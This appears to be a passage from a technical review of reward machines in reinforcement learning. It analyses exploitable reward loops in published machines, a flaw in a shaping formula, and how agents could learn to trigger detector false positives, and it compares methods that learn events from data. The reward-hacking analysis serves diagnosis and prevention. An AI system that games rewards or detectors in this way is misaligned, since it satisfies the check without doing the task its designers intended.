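The table leaves out transitions that stay in the same state, which all give a reward of 0. The Craftium row assumes that each reward belongs to the event named beside it, because the printed rewards for stone, iron and diamond are attached to transitions that do not exist.

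KeyCorridor, Craftium and the room exit in UnlockToUnlock fail the second condition. This may not matter much, because an agent can't collect these rewards repeatedly and so gains nothing by stopping early. They could also meet the condition if the environment's own reward counts as part of the final reward.

The DoorKey loop sums to zero only without discounting. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Creus Castanver and colleagues used, an agent that picks up the key and drops it on the next step gains

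$$0.2 - 0.99 \times 0.2 = 0.002.$$

The reward from repeating the loop is too small to be a problem. Its discounted total never exceeds the 0.2 the agent received for the first pickup, no matter how often the agent repeats it. Opening the door and reaching the goal earns far more.

Discounting exposes a larger gap in the argument, because the two conditions don't prevent the machine from rewarding a detour. In state $u_2$ of the KeyCorridor machine, the agent has the key and can go straight to the red doorway for 0.5, or pass through the purple doorway first for an extra 0.25. Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps, while the other reaches the purple doorway after 5 steps and the red one after 14. The discounted rewards are

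$$0.99^{10} \times 0.5 \approx 0.45 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.99^{5} \times 0.25 + 0.99^{14} \times 0.5 \approx 0.67.$$

The agent gets more reward by taking the detour, although the original task favors the shorter route. A four-step delay reduces the environment's reward of 1 by less than 0.04, so including that reward doesn't change the result. Raising the machine's final reward to 1, which would make KeyCorridor satisfy both conditions, doesn't change it either (the totals become 0.90 and 1.11). Four wasted steps are harmless in a grid world, but the same incentive could lead a robot to take an unnecessary risk for an optional reward.

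### The loop in the Meta-World machine

The Meta-World machine fails the first condition. As printed, it gives these rewards to a robot arm that grasps an object and lets it go:

| Event | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper comes near the object | $u_0 \to u_1$ | 0.2 |
| Gripper grasps the object | $u_1 \to u_2$ | 0.4 |
| Gripper releases the object | $u_2 \to u_0$ | −0.4 |

The robot gains 0.2 from each loop. The gripper is still near the object after releasing it, so the robot can start again immediately. Completing the task earns at most $0.2 + 0.4 + 0.8 + 1.5 = 2.9$ from the machine, and fifteen loops earn 3.0. The robot could also finish the task after looping, so without discounting, its best plan would be to loop as long as possible and complete the task just before time ran out.

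Discounting makes a slow loop less rewarding. At a discount factor of 0.99, repeating the loop forever is worth about 6.9 if each pass takes three steps, but only about 1.3 if each takes twenty. A real gripper needs some time to open and close, so the loop may be less attractive than it looks from the undiscounted total.

The fault is that releasing the object cancels the reward for the grasp but also lets the robot earn the approach reward again. The designer could bring the loop's total reward down to zero either by sending the machine back to $u_1$ instead of $u_0$ or by raising the penalty to 0.6.

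This arithmetic contradicts the statement that all the machines satisfy the proposition, but the machine that Creus Castanver and colleagues ran may differ from the printed one. The Craftium listing must contain errors, so the Meta-World listing may too. Agents trained with their machines also outperformed agents with only the sparse reward on most Meta-World tasks, which would be surprising if the machines' agents had spent their time looping. However, the robot might not have discovered the loop.

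The critic model is supposed to catch rewards that an agent could exploit, but a short program could more reliably check every loop for rewards that add up to more than zero.

The person who rescaled the Meta-World rewards had a different problem to fix. Agents grasped the object without moving it to its target. Creus Castanver and colleagues don't give the original values, so the exact cause is unclear, but the printed values show how scale can matter. Suppose a robot holding the object tries to carry it to the target, and receives 0.8 if it succeeds or −0.4 if it drops the object. Ignoring any later rewards, the attempt is worthwhile if it succeeds more than a third of the time. If success earned only 0.2, the attempt would have to succeed more than two-thirds of the time. A robot that is still learning drops things often, so it might stop trying.

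An agent stuck in this way may have a sound reward function and could escape by exploring more. More exploration would worsen the problem of the Meta-World loop, because the robot would be more likely to find it.

### Potential-based shaping

Potential-based shaping is a way to add intermediate rewards without changing which policies are optimal. The designer gives each machine state $u$ a number $\Phi(u)$, called its potential, and adds

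$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(u') - \Phi(u)$$

to the reward at every step, including steps on which the machine stays in the same state. Over an episode of $T$ steps, nearly all the terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F_t = \gamma^T \Phi(u_T) - \Phi(u_0).$$

If the potential is zero when the episode ends, the shaping adds only $-\Phi(u_0)$ to the return. Every episode starts in the same machine state, so this amount is the same for every policy and the ranking of policies doesn't change.

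Shaping would remove the small gain from the DoorKey loop. If the potential is 0 in $u_0$ and 0.2 in $u_1$, picking up the key gives a shaping reward of $0.99 \times 0.2 = 0.198$, each further step with the key gives $-0.002$, and dropping it gives $-0.2$. The discounted sum of these rewards is exactly zero however long the agent holds the key. Shaping would also remove the gain from the Meta-World loop, because the penalty for returning to $u_0$ would offset the rewards for both the grasp and the approach.

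Parac and Ardon compute the potentials automatically by working backward from the end of the machine and multiplying by 0.9 for each transition still to come. For the task of visiting three triangles in order, the potentials are 0.729 at the start, 0.81 after the first triangle and 0.9 after the second. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent earns $0.99 \times 0.81 - 0.729 \approx 0.073$ for reaching the first triangle, whereas the machine's own reward would be 0.

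A misleading potential can still slow learning. In an extended version, Parac and Ardon also used the vision-language model's estimates of how close the agent was to the next event. When an event required two propositions, they took the lower of the two estimates. An agent looking for a blue circle could then appear close to its goal while standing between a blue triangle and a red circle, even though the blue circle was on the other side of the grid. They blame this overestimation for the lack of benefit on two GeoGrid tasks. On the three-triangle task, the estimates sped up early learning, but noise in them sometimes lowered final performance.

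Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, apply potential-based shaping to subgoals from a language model. The model lists the subgoals for a task, such as picking up a key, and then scores from 0 to 1 how close the agent is to completing the current one. The potential is a multiple of that score. They argue that the scores can be wrong in any state without changing the optimal policies. They tested this with four potentials on a problem with three states, including one potential with values up to 20 times the real reward, and the best policy stayed the same each time.

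Their formula has a flaw when the subgoal changes. It uses the old subgoal $g$ for both potentials:

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s', g) - \Phi(s, g).$$

The terms cancel only if the first potential uses the new subgoal, $g'$. Suppose the score for "pick up the key" rises from 0.6 to 1 when the agent takes the key, and the next subgoal, "open the door", starts with a score of 0.2. If the potential equals the score and the discount factor is 0.99, the correct shaping reward is $0.99 \times 0.2 - 0.6 \approx -0.40$, but the printed formula gives $0.99 \times 1 - 0.6 = 0.39$. The difference is a bonus that no later term cancels, so the agent can gain from completing subgoals that don't help with the task. The three-state check could not reveal this because it didn't involve a change of subgoal. The shaping in RM-VLM avoids the flaw by using the new machine state for the first potential.

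The experiments in the same paper don't show whether the shaping helps an agent learn. Hounwanou and colleagues trained agents on a small DoorKey grid but switched the shaping off, because scoring every step with a language model would have taken weeks on their hardware. The agents also never advanced past the first subgoal, because the language model wrote subgoals such as "Move down to reach the wall", while the completion detector checked for phrases such as "unlock the door".

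Shaping can't correct an event that means the wrong thing, because it preserves the optimal policies of the reward it supplements. If the only real reward is for `entered_goal_room`, shaping will help the agent reach the leftmost five columns sooner. In ARM-FM, the environment also supplies a reward for the real task. If designers used ARM-FM's machine events only to compute a potential, a bad event could slow learning but wouldn't change the best policy. RM-VLM has no separate task reward, so the event that completes the machine has to be right.

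### When an agent exploits a detector

A detector's random errors affect an agent whatever it is trying to do. Exploitation occurs when training makes errors more frequent because they lead to reward. The agent only has to repeat actions that happened to earn a reward, and it doesn't need to understand the detector.

Random errors can themselves create an opportunity for exploitation. Suppose a detector falsely reports success on 2% of frames, independently, and the machine ends the episode with a reward of 1 as soon as it receives a report. An agent that does nothing can expect a discounted reward of

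$$\frac{0.02}{1 - 0.99 \times 0.98} \approx 0.67.$$

An agent that completes the task in 60 steps, ignoring false reports on the way, receives about 0.55. Waiting therefore earns more than completing the task if the task takes more than about 40 steps.

The agent can earn even more reward if the errors depend on what it does. For example, the same detector might be wrong only when the gripper covers the drawer handle, which happens in 2% of the recorded frames. A robot that learned to hold its gripper there would raise the false positive rate from 2% to 100%.

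A belief over machine states offers limited protection, because its error rates come from recordings made before the agent found this position. If the detector's true positive rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 2%, the belief update multiplies the odds that the drawer is open by $0.9 / 0.02 = 45$ after one report and by 2,025 after two. But once the gripper covers the handle, the reports provide no evidence, because the detector would produce them whether or not the drawer was open.

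An agent exploits flawed detector code by satisfying its test without doing what the event's name describes. Averaging over frames or keeping a belief would not help, because a test like the one for the leftmost five columns gives the same answer every time.

Neither Creus Castanver and colleagues nor Parac and Ardon report an agent that learned to trigger a detector falsely, but their experiments gave agents few chances to do so. ARM-FM's detectors read the simulator's true state, and the environment's own reward favored finishing the task. Most agents in RM-VLM learned from fixed recordings, so they could not try new ways to trigger the detector falsely, although they could learn to copy recorded actions that preceded a false report. The other RM-VLM agents learned by acting in GeoGrid, where the classifier made almost no mistakes.

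The traffic-light test by Li and colleagues is closer to exploitation, because the car could gain by reversing through a red light that its detector missed.

To distinguish exploitation from random error, a tester can compare the detector's labels with correct ones on both the original recordings and episodes from the trained policy. If the false positive rate is 2% on the recordings and 30% on the policy's episodes, training has moved the agent towards situations in which the detector fails. The agent may have moved there because false positives earned it reward, or because the task requires those situations. To find out which, the tester could train a second agent with correct labels and measure the detector's error rate on that agent's episodes.

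## Can the events or detectors be learned from data instead?

Agents can learn detectors from labeled recordings, and in small environments they can also learn the events themselves from rewards or from an expert's behavior. These methods avoid a language model's mistakes in naming and detecting events. But most of them need an existing reward signal or demonstration of the task, and a designer writing a new reward machine often has neither.

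### Learned detectors for propositions that a person chose

Ground-Compose-Reinforce, the method from Li and colleagues, removes only the handwritten detectors. A person still chooses the propositions and supplies recordings with the correct label at every step, and a neural network learns to predict those labels. The agent can then train on any reward machine over those propositions, computing its own labels and rewards.

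The GeoGrid recordings were 5,000 episodes of 100 random steps each. For DrawerWorld, a simulated robot arm with two drawers and three boxes, the researchers steered the arm by hand through 350 episodes, handling at most one box in each. They labeled both sets with a handwritten program, so the experiments still need handwritten detectors, but only to label the recordings. On a real robot, people might have to label the frames themselves, and the GeoGrid set alone has half a million steps.

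The same recordings also teach the agent how close it is to each event. For every proposition and its negation, a network estimates a value that is near 1 if the agent can soon make it true and near 0 if it can't. In GeoGrid, the discount factor is 0.97, so an object $k$ steps away has a value of about $0.97^k$. Five propositions need only ten such values, which the method combines to cover any formula:

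$$V_{A \wedge B}(s) \approx \min(V_A(s), V_B(s)), \qquad V_{A \vee B}(s) \approx \max(V_A(s), V_B(s)).$$

If a transition has the formula $\varphi$, gives the reward $r$ and leads to $u'$, its estimated value is

$$V_\varphi(s)\,\bigl(r + \gamma\, v(u')\bigr),$$

where $v(u')$ is a rough value for the next machine state that ignores the agent's position. The agent takes the highest estimate among the available transitions.

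Suppose the next event is "blue and circle", and one more event is then needed to complete the task for a reward of 1. The agent is two steps from a blue triangle, three from a red circle and ten from the blue circle. The minimum gives $0.97^3 \approx 0.91$ for the next event, but the correct value is $0.97^{10} \approx 0.74$. With the published settings, $v(u')$ is also 0.74, as if the last event were always ten steps away. The full estimate is therefore $0.91 \times 0.97 \times 0.74 \approx 0.65$, compared with 0.53 if the next event had the correct value.

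The agent uses these estimates as potentials for reward shaping, so in theory the errors can slow learning but can't change which policy is best. But Li and colleagues weakened that guarantee by leaving the discount factor out of the shaping reward, because agents learned much better without it.

Here are the average returns, next to the best return in the recordings:

| Task | Best recording | Full method | Without shaping |
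|---|---|---|---|
| GeoGrid: three triangles in order | 1 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| GeoGrid: the same, repeatedly | 3 | 5.36 | 4.68 |
| GeoGrid: all six objects, in color order | 1 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| GeoGrid: three colors in order, never a triangle | 1 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| DrawerWorld: hold up the red box | 736 | 1,538 | 0 |
| DrawerWorld: find and lift the green box | 1 | 0.61 | 0 |

The agent also learned to pick up all three boxes in order, which no recording shows. Li and colleagues compared this approach with a network trained on the same recordings to predict the reward for each whole task. In DrawerWorld, agents trained on that network's predictions earned high predicted rewards but almost no real ones. Learning the propositions separately prevented this failure, at least on these tasks.

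Correct labels may not always be necessary. In RM-VLM's online experiments on GeoGrid, agents performed as well with a classifier trained on the vision-language model's nearly perfect labels as with one trained on correct labels. When Parac, Ardon and colleagues also replaced the learned values with the model's progress estimates, agents again reached the same final performance on all four tasks.

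A language model can also write the reward machines for Ground-Compose-Reinforce. Li and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and the newer o3 the list of propositions and a description of each GeoGrid task, five times per task. GPT-4o wrote a correct machine every time for three tasks, but all five of its machines for the six-object task had one wrong transition. o3 wrote a correct machine every time.

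### Formulas over raw observations

Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, remove the labeling function altogether. Their transitions have formulas, called guards, that refer directly to the numbers in the environment state. In one task, an agent in an office has to visit the left inner office, then the right one, and then return to its starting point, for rewards of 1, 2 and 10. In the version with continuous coordinates, the guard for the first transition is

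$$x \ge 5 \;\wedge\; x < 6 \;\wedge\; y \ge 5 \;\wedge\; y < 6.$$

An ordinary reward machine would use a proposition here, such as "at the left office", and a detector would check the coordinates. The guard checks them inside the machine instead, so the machine works with standard environments, which output only states and rewards. A person still has to write the guard, or an algorithm has to learn it.

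The QSRM algorithm takes a finished machine as input. It keeps a separate table of action values for each machine state and uses every real step to update all of them. As expected, QSRM gave exactly the same results as the corresponding algorithm for ordinary reward machines, because the two kinds of machine differ only in where the test takes place.

LSRM learns the machine as well. Like Xu and colleagues' algorithm, it looks for the smallest machine that fits its counterexamples, the episodes in which an earlier machine predicted the wrong reward. A constraint solver searches for the machine and chooses its guards. Depending on the version of LSRM, the user supplies either the possible guards or only a template, such as "each coordinate lies in some interval", for which the solver finds the numbers.

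Krug and Neider tested both versions on two office tasks and on a simulated car that had to climb the hill on the right, nearly stop in the valley, and then climb the hill on the left. LSRM learned optimal policies in the office with whole-number coordinates and good but imperfect ones in the continuous environments. Ordinary deep Q-learning did worse, even with the last 100 states as input. The learned boundaries for the guard above were within about 0.002 of the true ones.

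These guards are easy to learn because a location is already a range of coordinates. A 64 × 64 pixel image with three color channels has 12,288 numbers, so an interval for each would need 24,576 boundaries, and those intervals still couldn't describe an open drawer seen from different angles. The proof that LSRM finds an equivalent machine also assumes that the template can express the true guards, so a poor template has the same effect as a vocabulary that is too coarse.

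### Symbols learned from rewards

Neural reward machines replace the labeling function with a neural network that can process images. In the original version, a person supplies the reward machine, and the network learns which symbol each observation should produce. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) learns the reward machine too.

The network turns each observation into a probability $\tilde{p}_j$ for each symbol $j$. A table $T_j$ gives the probabilities of moving between machine states when symbol $j$ occurs, and a table $R$ gives the probabilities of the possible rewards in each machine state. The model then computes

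$$\tilde{q}_t = \sum_j \tilde{p}_{t,j}\,\tilde{q}_{t-1} T_j, \qquad \tilde{r}_t = \tilde{q}_t R,$$

where $\tilde{q}_t$ is the belief over machine states and $\tilde{r}_t$ is the predicted distribution over rewards. The first formula is the same calculation as independent belief updating, except that training can adjust every number in it. The model compares its predictions with the rewards the agent received and changes the network and both tables to reduce the error. The policy receives $\tilde{q}_t$ along with the observation.

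The method needs only episodes with rewards, not labels. Dewidar and Umili tested it on grid tasks that involved visiting some items and sometimes avoiding others, with either coordinates or 64 × 64 images as input. Agents using it generally earned more reward than agents with recurrent networks, and the results for images and coordinates were similar. Allowing 30 machine states instead of 5 made little difference. However, they gave the model the true number of symbols, which a designer wouldn't normally know.

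The learned symbols aren't unique. If the network swapped symbols 1 and 2 everywhere and the model also swapped $T_1$ and $T_2$, every predicted reward would stay the same. Five symbols can be ordered in $5! = 120$ ways, and five machine states with a fixed starting state can be ordered in $4! = 24$ ways, which gives 2,880 equivalent versions. The choice among them doesn't affect the agent's training, but it matters to a person who wants to write a new task, because "avoid symbol 3" means nothing until someone has checked which observations produce symbol 3. The network also can't learn from the rewards to distinguish two kinds of object that the task always treats alike.

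### Symbols learned from an expert's behavior

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) uses neither labels nor rewards. The method needs a model of how the environment works, an upper limit on the number of machine states, and the probability that an expert would take each action after any given history.

Suppose the expert patrols four rooms in the order A, B, C, D. From the same corridor cell, it heads for B after visiting A and for C after visiting B. This difference must come from the expert's memory, so the two histories must lead to different machine states. The method collects many such pairs, and a solver looks for a labeling function and transitions that lead the two histories in each pair to different states. A separate step from earlier work then finds rewards that would explain the expert's behavior.

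Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of up to $|S|\,u_{\max}^2$ steps contain all the useful evidence, where $|S|$ is the number of environment states and $u_{\max}$ is the limit on machine states. For a 4 × 4 grid and four machine states, that is 256 steps, but histories of up to nine steps were enough in the experiments. On the patrol task, the solver returned 36 solutions, which were the 6 × 6 ways of renaming the labels and machine states. On a task of carrying items between two locations while avoiding a danger zone, it returned 12 solutions, which also differed only in the names of labels and machine states.

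Even at nine steps, the patrol task produced about 414 million pairs, taking up 25 GB. The active version queries only the pairs that split the remaining candidates most evenly, so one answer can eliminate up to half of them. This reduced the storage to 0.15 GB and roughly halved the running time. The experiments still had only 16 environment states, and Shehab and colleagues describe the work as a foundation, not a finished practical method. With real demonstrations, the action probabilities would be estimates, and a chance difference between the estimates for two histories could be mistaken for evidence of memory.

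### Task progress without events

In *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*, Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026) train a policy without including events in its input or building an automaton. A predictor network uses the whole history to estimate the probability that the agent will complete the task. An actor network chooses actions based on the current state and the predictor's internal features, which replace the machine state.

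The predictor learns from past episodes labeled by whether the agent completed the task. Labeling them still requires a detector of some kind, though it can run after the episode ends.

The features can replace the machine state if the predictor can distinguish the machine states. Brozovich and colleagues prove that an optimal policy needs only the current environment state and the features if the predictor's error is at most $\epsilon$ and, in any given environment state, the success probabilities of any two machine states differ by more than $4\epsilon$. The second condition can fail in simple tasks. If a GeoGrid agent must visit a red and a blue object in either order, and is halfway between them after visiting one, its chance of success may be the same whichever one it visited, even though the correct next moves are opposite. The features might still differ in such a case, but the proof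 doesn't guarantee it.

The approach can also handle tasks that no finite automaton can express, such as doing one thing exactly as many times as another. Brozovich and colleagues report that it did well on such a task in a grid world and outperformed automaton-based methods in navigation with a simulated four-legged robot.

### Comparison with events from a language model

| Method | Human labels | Rewards or demonstrations | Can a person read the result? | Tested on |
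|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARM-FM | None | None needed to write the machine | Yes, as event names and code | Simulator variables |
| RM-VLM | Example images and a small labeled set | Recordings without rewards | Yes, as named propositions | Simulated images |
| Li and colleagues | A label for every recorded step | Recordings, which need not show the task | Yes, though the detectors are neural networks | A symbolic grid and robot positions |
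| Krug and Neider (LSRM) | None | Rewards | Yes, if the state variables have clear meanings | Coordinates and speed |
| Dewidar and Umili | None | Rewards | Only after someone interprets the symbols | Coordinates and grid images |
| Shehab and colleagues | None | An expert's action probabilities | Only after someone interprets the symbols | 4 × 4 grids |
| Brozovich and colleagues | None per step, but a verdict on each episode | Success or failure | No | A grid world and a simulated robot |

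The main argument for learning from data is that data can correct mistakes. ARM-FM has no step that compares a faulty test, such as the column check in `entered_goal_room`, with the real task. If LSRM learned such a guard and it predicted a wrong reward, the episode would become a counterexample and the solver would have to change the machine. A detector trained on correct labels from the robot's own camera may also be more accurate than a general model.

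However, rewards contain only the distinctions that someone has built into them. DoorKey's environment gives a reward only at the goal, so the smallest machine that explains its rewards has one state and no event for the key or the door. Nothing in the rewards would lead LSRM to add those events. A language model adds them from general knowledge, and they guide the agent before it has ever reached the goal.

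Prohibitions are another reason to choose events in advance. A method that learns from rewards has to experience a violation before it can learn what to avoid. Dewidar and Umili saw their largest gains on tasks with forbidden items, and they attribute this to the frequent, immediate penalties. Learning from violations is acceptable in a grid world, but a designer would want a real robot to have the rule before its first attempt.

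A designer can also combine trained classifiers with a vision-language model. In OGBench-Scene, for example, the vision-language model detected the open drawer and window poorly. A designer could train a classifier on human-labeled frames for those two propositions and use the model for the other three.
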